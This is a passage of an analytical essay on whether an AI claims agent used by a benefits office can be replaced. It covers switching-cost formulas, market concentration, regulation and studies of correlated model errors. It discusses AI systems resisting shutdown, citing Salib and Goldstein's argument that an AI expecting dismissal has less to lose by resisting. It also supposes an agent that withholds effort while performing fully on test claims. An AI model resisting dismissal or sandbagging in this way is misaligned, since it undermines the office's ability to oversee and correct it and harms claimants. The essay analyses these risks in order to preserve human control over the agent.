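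The office's own right to dismiss its agent usually comes from a contract, which may also make the right expensive to use. Suppose the office would owe a $600,000 fee for ending the contract early. The fee would raise the switching cost from $1.2 million to $1.8 million. Spread over 24 months, it would raise the tolerated shortfall from $100,000 to $125,000 a month. The head of the office would still have the same right to dismiss the agent, but less reason to use it.

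A contract can also restrict how the office uses the agent, which was the issue in the US Defense Department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI had the right to leave if Cursor changed hands, and the office might reasonably ask in return for the right to leave without a fee if its provider changes hands.

At present the agent has no contract of its own to enforce. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing that for future AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals differ from people's. They argue that people and such systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by disabling the other, whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace. Their remedy is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Both sides could then gain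 from a long series of small trades, and would lose those gains by fighting. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the legal protection some animals have, would do little for human safety.

If they are right, a principal's power to dismiss an AI system at will may be part of the problem, because a system that expects people to switch it off has less to lose by resisting. An assessor who gave the highest score for an unlimited power of dismissal could be rewarding a dangerous arrangement. But an agent could have a right to make contracts without having a right to keep its job. Firms routinely dismiss human contractors by giving notice or paying them off, and an agent's right to notice or payment would work much like the early exit fee. Property rights might be a greater obstacle to replacing the agent. If it owned the procedures it had written for deciding claims,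 it could take them with it, and the office would have to write new ones before anyone else could do the work.

If a claims agent has no long-term goals of its own, the danger that Salib and Goldstein want to avert does not arise, and their argument gives the office no reason to limit its power to dismiss the agent.

A separate question is whether dismissal would harm the model at all. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, citing possible risks to the models' welfare as one reason. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a company that keeps them can run the model again.

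The commitment helps distinguish dismissing an agent from deleting the model it runs on. If the benefits office dismisses an agent that runs on a Claude model, other customers can still use the model. If Anthropic later retires the model, customers lose access but the weights remain. The model is gone only if someone deletes every copy. Someone who believes that deletion would wrong the model could therefore still accept that the office may dismiss its agent.

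Keeping the weights may not preserve everything that could matter. An agent that had decided claims for three years might also have notes and memories of its work, which the office would hold and could erase. The office also has a more ordinary reason to keep those records, since claimants may appeal and it will have to explain a dismissed agent's decisions.

Preservation does not protect the office either. Anthropic promised to store its old models but did not promise to supply them. If the office wanted a retired model back, it would have no right to it, even though the weights still existed.

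## Counting the alternatives

If the benefits office dismisses or loses its agent, something else has to decide the claims. A product directory might list dozens of agents, but few could take on 10,000 claims next month. The assessor should count only agents that the office may lawfully use, that hold the certificates it requires, that do the work well enough, and whose suppliers have spare capacity.

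Suppose the office starts with twelve agents. Four would send claimants' data abroad, which the ministry forbids, and three have no security certificate. Two more do badly when the office tries them on old claims, and one has a waiting list, which leaves two. Verint's shortlist of models shrank in much the same way.

The count should also record when each candidate could take over the work. An agent that still has to pass nine months of security checks is no help to an office whose provider has given it two weeks' notice. A sales page that promises unlimited scale doesn't commit the supplier to anything, so the supplier should confirm in writing how many claims it could handle and from what date.

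The formula for the tolerated shortfall sets a minimum for "well enough". The cost of switching, spread over the office's 24 months, is $50,000 a month. An alternative worth less than that would not cover the cost of switching to it, so the office would be better off with no agent at all. Benefits law would presumably set a much higher minimum, since an office can't knowingly hire an agent that gets most claims wrong.

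### Shares of each layer

Economists usually measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which owes half its name to the same Albert Hirschman who wrote about exit and voice. To calculate it, one squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the results:

**HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

The index is 10,000 when one provider has the whole market and 100 when a hundred providers have 1% each. Squaring the shares gives large providers more than proportional weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of providers, which is how many equal-sized providers would produce the same index.

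Suppose four firms provide the models behind all claims agents on the market, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The two largest firms run their models on one cloud, and the two smallest run theirs on another.

| Layer | Shares | Index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | 40, 30, 20 and 10% | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Clouds | 70 and 30% | 4,900 + 900 = 5,800 | 1.7 |

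An office that moved from the largest provider to the second largest would have a new model on the same cloud. The shared cloud would not matter if the office was leaving because the model decided claims badly. But if it was leaving because the cloud kept failing, the move would gain it nothing, and only the two smallest providers would count as alternatives. The assessor therefore has to count the alternatives separately for each layer that might give the office a reason to leave.

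In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) makes the same point about the real market, where several models may depend on one cloud firm or one chip supplier. His article is a narrative review and does not measure how common this is. The overlap can be less severe than in the table, because some providers sell the same model through several clouds, as OpenAI does through Microsoft and Amazon. That protects a customer if one cloud fails, but not if OpenAI retires the model.

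More seriously, the index records what customers have chosen, whereas the office needs to know what it could choose. If five agents were equally good and every office used the same one, the index would be 10,000, although any office could switch to another immediately. Ten providers with equal shares would give an index of 1,000, which suggests ample choice, but if all ten were fully booked, no office could switch.

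### Whether everyone could leave at once

Regulators of electricity markets have a test that takes capacity into account. Electricity is hard to store, and people barely use less of it when the wholesale price rises. On a hot afternoon, even a small generating company can therefore charge almost any price if the grid can't meet demand without it. Such a company is called a pivotal supplier. To test a company, the regulator divides the total amount that all the other suppliers could produce by demand. If the result is below 1, the company is pivotal.

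Suppose the model provider with 40% of the market leaves. The other three now serve 60% of demand and could expand to serve 85%, so the result is 0.85 and the provider is pivotal. They could absorb 25 of the provider's 40 percentage points of demand, leaving 15 unserved. Any one office could dismiss this provider, but they could not all do so at once.

Offices that plan separately might overlook a shortage of fallback capacity. If twenty benefits offices used the same provider and all named the same rival as their fallback, each plan could be sound on its own, but the rival might have room for only two of the offices. An office could reserve capacity in advance, which would make its exit more credible but leave less for the other nineteen. A ministry in charge of all twenty should therefore apply the replaceability test to their combined demand.

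Customers sometimes have to leave a provider all at once. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, every user lost it on the same day. Cloud outages have a similar effect while they last. According to *KI-Finanzaufsicht* (2026), a German investment site's summary of a Reuters report, a Google Cloud outage in October 2026 disrupted several European financial firms for hours, and a Microsoft outage the next month lasted a full day.

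The comparison with electricity is too pessimistic in one respect. When a power station closes, its generators stop, but a model provider that loses its customers may leave behind rented machines that could run other models. In the example, the three remaining providers would need only three-eighths of the departing provider's machines to serve everyone. They would still need the cloud firm to agree to rent them the machines, and time to set them up. If the cloud failed, the machines would be unavailable. Demand for AI is also more flexible than demand for electricity, because users can postpone tasks that aren't urgent, such as summarising old emails, though not tasks with fixed deadlines, such as paying benefits.

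It is hard for outsiders to establish how much spare capacity cloud firms have. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers use the new capacity almost as fast as it arrives. He was speaking on an earnings call, where he had an incentive to stress demand. But if he is even roughly right, an office should not assume that a large cloud firm will have capacity for it at short notice.

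### Concentration in 2026

The best recent figures are for cloud services. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) cites estimates by the analyst firm Synergy Research Group that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists smaller shares from the same data, including 4% each for Oracle and Alibaba, 3% for SpaceX and its AI business xAI, and 2% each for Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware.

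Squaring and adding those eight shares gives an index of about 1,340. If none of the remaining firms has more than 2%, they can add only about 50, so the effective number of clouds is a little over seven. A benefits office may have fewer alternatives than that. If its ministry had approved only the three largest clouds, their shares of the three firms' combined business would give an index of about 3,500 and an effective number of 2.9.

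The shares are revenue estimates, and they vary by source. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cites Statista's figures for the first quarter of 2026, which give AWS 28%, Azure 21% and Google 14%. A two-point difference between such estimates probably means little. Both sets of figures cover all cloud services, and AI accounts for only about a third of the market Synergy measures.

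Figures for models are poorer. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British financial firms to name their main suppliers. The three most common model providers made up 44% of those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The top three cloud providers had about three-quarters of cloud use. The model figure is based on mentions, so a provider behind one minor chatbot may count as much as one behind a bank's fraud checks. It is also a combined share, so it could mean three providers with about 15% each or one with 40% and two very small ones. An assessor should be especially careful with market shares published by investors, who may own part of a company they are ranking, and should check whether the figures measure spending,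 usage or customers.

Agents look more varied than the models they run on. Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so an office with ten agents on its list might have only three models to choose from, and those models may be similar to one another.

The Financial Stability Board calls specialised AI chips the most concentrated part of the supply chain, though it gives no market shares for them. There is some sign of competition, as TelecomTV reports that Google's sales of its own AI chips to other data-centre operators contributed meaningfully to its cloud revenue growth. The benefits office would rarely choose a chip itself, so its alternatives would depend on whether its cloud firm had bought more than one kind and whether the office's model could run on them.

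### The European Union's cloud investigation

In June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, the two largest clouds, AWS and Azure, were "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. A gatekeeper is a large platform that businesses have to go through to reach their customers, and it has extra duties, such as letting customers take their data elsewhere.

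Neither AWS nor Azure meets the law's numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) relies instead on their entrenched customers, high switching costs and long-standing lead. It also argues that customers now choose a cloud largely for its AI tools, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the resulting demand within their own ecosystems. If so, a benefits office that chooses a cloud for one good model could also narrow its later options.

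AWS disputes this. Its spokesperson told ITPro in *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’* that European customers have more choice, lower prices and more flexibility than ever. Market figures partly support AWS, since its share of the world market fell by three points in a year while Google's rose by three. But AWS's revenue grew by 39% over the same year. In a market that grew by 55%, a firm can lose share without losing customers, because new spending goes elsewhere. The shift therefore shows that buyers have a choice when they start a project, but it is weak evidence that they can leave afterwards.

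The Commission had not made a final decision by the end of November 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to act that month. On 30 November, CNA reported that two people with direct knowledge expected a decision within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply, so even a December decision would not fully take effect until June 2027, and an office assessing its exit today cannot yet rely on those rules.

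### What regulators measure

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has produced one of the more detailed lists of what to measure. It distinguishes how badly a firm would suffer if an AI service failed (criticality), how many services depend on the same few suppliers (concentration), and how easily a firm could switch to an alternative (substitutability). In early 2025 it surveyed its members about the data they collected and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

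| | What the board suggests measuring | What authorities were doing in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; the number of critical applications that outside firms supply; AI services named in banks' recovery plans | A few asked, and mostly relied on firms' own ratings |
| Concentration | How many services, and how many critical ones, depend on one provider or a connected group; market shares for models, hardware, infrastructure and data | Several looked at which providers firms used most, but few studied the supply chain |
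| Substitutability | Relative cost and performance; the cost and time of switching; the number of competitive providers; how many firms use vertically integrated systems | Little evidence that anyone assessed it in depth |

In a vertically integrated system, one company supplies several layers, such as the cloud and the model. Such a system often works well and is quick to set up, but leaving the company means replacing all those layers together.

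Authorities have therefore collected the least data on what the benefits office most needs to know. The value of its best alternative and the cost of switching both belong in the last row, and the office cannot calculate the tolerated shortfall without them. This gap is understandable, because a bank can look up who supplies its AI but has to test another supplier to find out whether it would be adequate. Fewer than half of the authorities collected AI data annually, and none did so more often.

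The official list of critical technology suppliers to European finance has a similar gap. A law known as DORA lets EU authorities directly supervise technology firms that banks and insurers depend on. *KI-Finanzaufsicht* reports that the list has 19 firms, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no pure AI companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Several officials expect such companies to be added, but nobody has set a date.

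The board warns that a firm with too many suppliers may have a system too complex to manage. The benefits office would have to test and certify every agent it kept in reserve, so two tested alternatives might be safer than a longer list of untested ones.

### The quality gap

The tolerated shortfall depends only on the best alternative, which might suggest that the office has no use for a second. It does have a use for one, because the best alternative may not be there when the office needs it. Suppose the supplier of the $450,000 agent withdraws it, and the next best is worth $350,000 a month. If switching costs the same as before, then

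D = ($500,000 − $350,000) + $50,000 = $200,000.

The incumbent could now withhold 40% of its value, twice as much as before, without giving the office a financial reason to leave. The withheld value could total $4.8 million over two years. The incumbent and the office's rights over it have not changed, and the office may not notice that a product it never bought is no longer available.

The replacement worth $350,000 might well be an agent running on an open model. Proprietary models have generally performed better. The Financial Stability Board noted that on 1 July 2025 only six of the top 25 models on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, had open licences. That count is old for such a fast-moving field, and votes on chatbot answers are weak evidence of how well a model handles benefit claims. But a downloaded model has a great advantage as a reserve because its developer can't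 take it back. If the office keeps a copy and has machines to run it on, its best alternative is worth at least as much as that model.

People often describe the gap between open and proprietary models in months. If open models trail by six months, an office that switched to one would get roughly what the best model offered half a year ago. An office whose agent still decides the same simple claims might hardly notice the difference. But if the office has since given its agent disputed disability claims that only the newest model can handle, it would have to take those claims back from it. An office that keeps handing over harder work can therefore lose more by switching, even if the models stay equally far apart. Verint was in the easier position, since it settled on an open model for a service that only answered questions.

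### Whether turnover keeps agents replaceable

An optimist would say that no incumbent can become irreplaceable while the best model keeps changing. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5's removal from its API for only 16 months after its launch. By then the company had released several newer models, and rivals had released their own. In Li and colleagues' tests, the better choice between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra depended on the agent software. The Financial Stability Board says cheaper open models could help newcomers enter the market. On this view, a good alternative will always be available, because the previous best model is still nearly as good as the current one.

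That is probably true for ordinary work at present, but turnover helps the office less than it seems to. If a different agent took the lead every six months and the office always switched to it, each switch would cost $1.2 million. An agent worth $50,000 a month more than the old one would add only $300,000 before the next switch. The office would do better to keep its current agent and let the alternatives improve.

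The first switch is also harder to justify if the office expects to switch again soon. If it expected to replace even the $450,000 agent after 12 months, D would be $150,000 rather than $100,000, just as it would for a director who planned only a year ahead. Rapid turnover thus keeps the alternatives good but leaves the office less time to recover the cost of switching, so it helps most when switching is cheap.

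The optimist could be wrong, because the lead may stop changing hands. Marciniak describes a loop that could cause this, in which more computing power makes better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more computing power. The Financial Stability Board describes a similar loop with data. It also points out that reasoning models, which work through problems in steps, need less investment to train but cost more to run. The lower training cost may let newcomers in, while the higher running cost may favour companies with large data centres.

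A lasting lead by the incumbent would weaken the office's option to leave, even if no alternative got worse. Suppose the incumbent improves until it is worth $800,000 a month, while the best alternative stays at $450,000. D rises to $400,000, half of what the incumbent is worth. The office is much better off as long as the incumbent serves it well, so nobody there is likely to object. But if the incumbent began to withhold $390,000 of that value each month, the office would still have no financial reason to replace it.

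Neither side can settle the matter from market shares, because how long an agent has led the market doesn't show how much better it is than its rivals. The office needs to know how much more valuable the incumbent is than the best alternative on the office's own claims. It could measure this by giving both the same batch of past claims every few months and having caseworkers check the answers. If the difference kept growing, the office would have reason to hold back its hardest claims from the incumbent while it still had people who could decide them.

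## Checking whether the alternatives differ

Suppose the benefits office's agent rejects valid claims from self-employed people because it counts their revenue as income without deducting their costs. The office has shortlisted a rival agent from another provider, running on another cloud. If the rival makes the same mistake, the office can switch next month and these claims will still be rejected.

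A capability monoculture is a market in which all the available agents have similar abilities, errors and dispositions. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin every field if they all grow the same crop.

### How different firms' agents come to share faults

Shared training data is one reason separate models can fail the same people, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 belongs to a small group with an unusual entitlement, and several firms train their models on the same 1,000 past claims. There is a 37% chance that those claims include nobody from the group. If so, the models would have no evidence that its members qualify, and all of them might reject the group while deciding nearly everyone else's claims correctly. Training again on the same data would not help. With 5,000 claims, the chance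 of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Real models learn from far more text, but one country's rules for one kind of claimant may still be rare in it.

Firms also build on one another's models. Perplexity made Decider, a model that grades text against a list of criteria, by further training Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that Decider's training code also uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the training examples. Training a model on another model's outputs (distillation) can also teach it that model's mistakes. An office that left OpenAI for an agent built on Decider might encounter some of the same errors. Outsiders can't tell how many, because Perplexity has not published how much of the data GPT-5.6 Sol labelled.

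Agents with nothing in common can still misread the same rule. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs written independently to the same specification often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had interpreted ambiguous passages the same way. If the office's instructions are vague about how to treat business costs, any agent might misread them. Rewriting the instructions would take much less work than replacing the agent, so the office should try that first.

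### When everyone uses the same algorithm

The best-known theoretical result on monoculture comes from a model of hiring in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the human evaluators make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

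Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however good human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that would lead two firms to hire worse people overall if both used it than if both relied on human evaluators. Each firm would still do better to use the algorithm, whatever the other did.

The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the runner-up on that list. Second, a firm choosing second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because that firm was more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

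Kleinberg and Raghavan explain why independence helps with the example of a committee filling two posts. The committee could hire the top two people from one day's ranking, or it could hire the top person, meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. If rankings satisfy the condition about disagreement, the second meeting is worthwhile because the committee gets a new judgement instead of using the old one twice.

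The result depends on how ranking errors are modeled. The conditions always hold in one standard model, and Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that they hold in another for pools of three candidates. In a third, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. The loss can also be small: about 4% in one of their examples, while in another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave threat to overall welfare there.

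Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a shared algorithm need not shut more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same and someone who comes second at one firm may come first at the next, once the winner has taken the first job. This defence hardly applies to benefit claims, because rejecting one valid claim does not free a payment for someone else.

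Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information that several independent judgements would supply. This objection is the one that matters for replaceability, because a benefits office replacing its agent is like the committee that meets again the next day. The office gains little if the new agent has the same list as the old one.

### How often models make the same mistakes

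*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. It uses only those questions because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models on a Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced about 13%. That leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random picks. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found that the models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

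Models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average are estimated to give the same answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. An office that shortlists only the most accurate models may therefore be choosing the ones that make the most similar mistakes. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this pattern, since good models would then agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

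Newer studies find similar overlap in other kinds of work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. The figure was almost the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

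That correlation is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The comparison with human forecasters is more informative. They did much better on the same questions, with an error score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. But the humans could follow the news at the time, while the models had only the question and some background.

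Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one statement followed from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters would carry as much information as the nine models:

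**Effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]**

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2, so an office with nine agents on its shortlist might have little more than two independent opinions to choose from. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the result above about 2.6.

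Kohli's models included GPT-4o and others that are now old, but Rao and Callison-Burch tested recent ones. They studied Jev, a model from TypeSafe that grades text by giving a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing out any reasoning. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and checked how three models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had graded the same 84 items. Of the three models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. When they did the same with Decider, the other models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with an expected 48%.

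Some of these "errors" are debatable. Of Jev's 84 errors, 72 came from datasets with several human raters per item, and in 62 of those cases the raters had disagreed.

Agents can have similar preferences as well as similar errors. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents each chose among 20 carriers every day. On the first day, agents running on GPT sent 34 to 38 of their 50 requests to the same carrier. That carrier was also the most common first choice among agents running on Claude or Gemini. Dividing the 50 agents among the three providers had no clearly detectable effect on how concentrated the market became.

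The agents may simply have recognised a good carrier. The models also differed, since two providers' agents concentrated their choices more when given longer lists, while Claude's did not. Still, a customer who disliked the popular carrier would have gained little by switching to another provider's agent.

### Whether the agreement is excessive

Agents may fail on the same questions just because those questions are hard. Suppose half of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly claims are easy, and two agents both get all of these right. On the hard half, each agent gets 40% wrong, independently of the other, so each is wrong on 20% of all claims. Both are wrong on 40% of 40% of the 5,000 hard claims, or 800. Someone who knew only the overall error rates and assumed the errors were independent would expect 20% of 20% of all claims, or 400. The agents would look suspiciously alike, even though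 neither had influenced the other and they shared no special defect.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show that this problem affects published estimates. They reanalysed the two leaderboards using a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

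However, their method has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If nearly all the models share a blind spot, the method will attribute the resulting errors to hard questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, they found almost no excess correlation between them. It appeared once they added other companies' models, which got different questions wrong. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline for expected agreement can account for any amount of observed agreement. Estimates of monoculture therefore depend on the analyst's choice of baseline, models and questions.

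Jo and colleagues still conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face. The models there formed two clusters that matched who had built them and which family they came from, rather than a division between subjects such as mathematics and reading. They could not determine whether there is monoculture on HELM, because its models may be too similar to reveal what they have in common.

Kohli's result is also fairly robust to the criticism, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer. The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Difficulty explained only about 7% of that gap, or 13.5% with a finer scale. But a question that people find easy may still be hard for every language model, so this only partly answers the criticism.

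The benefits office can assess its exit without settling the dispute. In the example with easy and hard claims, the incumbent gets 2,000 claims wrong, and the rival would get 800 of those wrong too. The rival would thus repeat 40% of the incumbent's errors even though there is no monoculture in Jo and colleagues' sense. The statistical independence of the agents' errors doesn't help a claimant whom both wrongly reject.

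The cause affects what the office should do next. If the agents share a gap in their training data, the office could look for one trained on different data. If the claims are hard for every model, a longer search would probably waste money, and the office would do better to keep caseworkers who can decide those claims.

### What a shared fault does to the tolerated shortfall

The earlier formula for the tolerated shortfall assumed that the replacement would have none of the incumbent's fault. To relax that assumption, let s be the shared fault, meaning the fraction of the incumbent's shortfall that the replacement would reproduce, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the incumbent falls short by x dollars a month, the replacement falls short by s × x. The office now gains by switching if

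(Va − s × x) × T − C > (Vi − x) × T.

Dividing by T and collecting the terms in x gives

(1 − s) × x > (Vi − Va) + C/T,

so the tolerated shortfall becomes

**D = [(Vi − Va) + C/T] / (1 − s)**

With no shared fault, D is still $100,000 a month. If s is 0.6, D rises to $100,000 / 0.4 = $250,000 a month, or 50% of the incumbent's value. At that shortfall, the incumbent would deliver $250,000 a month, or $6 million over 24 months. The replacement would lose $150,000 of its $450,000 a month to the same fault and deliver $7.2 million over the same period, which leaves $6 million after the $1.2 million switching cost.

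| Shared fault (s) | Tolerated shortfall per month | Share of incumbent's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 20% |
| 0.2 | $125,000 | 25% |
| 0.4 | $167,000 | 33% |
| 0.6 | $250,000 | 50% |
| 0.8 | $500,000 | 100% |

If s is above 0.8, switching would not be worth the cost even if the fault wiped out the incumbent's entire value. As s approaches 1, D grows without limit, because the office would spend $1.2 million on the switch and still have the same problem.

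The value of s depends on why the office wants to leave. If the provider raises its fees, a rival that sets its own prices need not follow, so s may be close to 0 and D about $100,000. If the agent and its rival misread the same regulation, s could be 0.6 or more. Switching can therefore give the same office a fairly credible way to escape high fees but only a nominal way to escape unfair decisions, and a single replaceability score would hide this difference.

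Va has to be the alternative's value before the shared fault. If the office measured Va on claims where the alternative had already made the shared mistake, Va would include that damage, and dividing by 1 − s would count it twice. In that case, the office should compare the two agents' values with their faults included.

### Estimating the shared fault

The office can estimate s with the same test on past claims that it uses to compare the agents' value, provided that each agent gets the same documents and instructions. The most useful claims are those that the incumbent got wrong. Suppose the caseworkers find 200 such claims, which together cost $80,000, and a candidate repeats 90 of the errors. If those 90 include most of the expensive disability cases and account for $48,000, s is 0.6. The formula uses this share of the cost, rather than the 45% share of the errors, because D is in dollars.

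If the incumbent gets 4% of claims wrong, caseworkers would have to check about 5,000 random claims to find 200 errors. Reviewing only the claims on which two agents disagree would save time, but it would miss every shared error in yes-or-no decisions, because two agents that are both wrong give the same answer. Successful appeals are an easier source of known errors, though they leave out claimants who gave up.

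Another AI model would also be a poor substitute for the caseworkers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Some of the incumbent's errors will have been bad luck, so the office should retest the incumbent too on the claims it got wrong. If it now repeats errors worth only two-thirds of the original loss, an identical copy would do the same, although the copy's true s is 1. A candidate that repeats 60% of the loss is hardly better than the incumbent, and dividing 60% by 67% gives an s of about 0.9. The office should also include claims that the incumbent decided correctly, because a candidate may make new mistakes on them, which would lower Va.

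The estimate of s needs to be most precise when s is high. If the office estimates s at 0.6, give or take 0.1, D might be anywhere from $200,000 to $333,000. Past errors can only show how far the agents share faults that have already appeared. An agent that deliberately withheld effort might still make a full effort on test claims, and a new regulation could expose a shared misunderstanding that no old claim would reveal.

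Published rates of agreement in error do not measure s. Kim and colleagues' 60% on Helm covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out the incumbent's errors that a rival would correct. If a rival correctly answered half of the questions the incumbent got wrong, and gave the incumbent's wrong answer to 60% of the rest, it would repeat only 30% of the incumbent's errors. The benefits office's s of 0.6 matches the Helm figure only by coincidence.

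Spiro's 0.77 and Kohli's 0.391 are correlations, so they do not measure what fraction of a loss would recur. Rao and Callison-Burch's 96% comes closer, since they started with one model's errors and counted how often others repeated them. But they chose the errors about which Jev was most confident, weighted them equally, and studied grading. The office could use their method but would need to calculate its own figure.

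### Close substitutes and different ones

An agent that works much like the incumbent is an attractive replacement because it is probably nearly as useful and the office can keep most of its instructions and connections. But two agents may work alike because they have the same base model or learned from the same data, which also makes them more likely to share faults. If the office chooses the agent that is easiest to switch to, the switch may therefore not correct the problem.

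Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, describe Jev as often "a cheap substitute" for the three general models but "a poor complement" to them. Jev often matched those models in accuracy, and they cost 29 to 325 times as much to run. But having Jev grade everything and pass its least certain verdicts to one of them improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader.

Suppose the benefits office has two candidates. One resembles the incumbent. The other has a different base model and training data. It is worth less and would cost twice as much to adopt, but it shares little of the incumbent's misreading of the rules. If the provider raises its fees, s is 0 for both candidates.

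| | Similar agent | Different agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value per month | $450,000 | $400,000 |
| Switching cost | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Shared fault if the incumbent misreads a rule | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Tolerated shortfall if fees rise | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Tolerated shortfall if the incumbent misreads a rule | $250,000 | $222,000 |

The similar agent is the better replacement if the problem is high fees, and the different one is slightly better if the problem is misread rules. With both available, the office would tolerate up to $100,000 a month in extra fees and $222,000 in losses from misreadings before switching. A small change in s would remove the different agent's advantage. If the similar agent's s were 0.5 instead of 0.6, its D for misreadings would fall to $200,000 and it would be the better choice in both cases. Testing a second candidate also costs money, so the office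 should estimate s before deciding that it needs one.

A good alternative doesn't have to share the incumbent's faults. On one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, of essays by people learning English, Decider matched the human grade 47% of the time, while the general models matched it 14% to 30% of the time, mostly because they graded too harshly. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain the difference, and Decider shared many errors with the same models on the other datasets. An alternative that shares some of the incumbent's faults can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that correlated failures do not by themselves make multiple versions of a program useless. Even with an s of 0.6, switching would remove 40% of the loss.

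Similar ability is an advantage as long as the errors differ. Two agents that each decide 96% of 10,000 monthly claims correctly would each get 400 wrong, and these might be the same 400 claims or entirely different ones. Their similar accuracy makes one an adequate stand-in for the other, but only the overlap in their errors determines whether switching would help the people the incumbent has failed.

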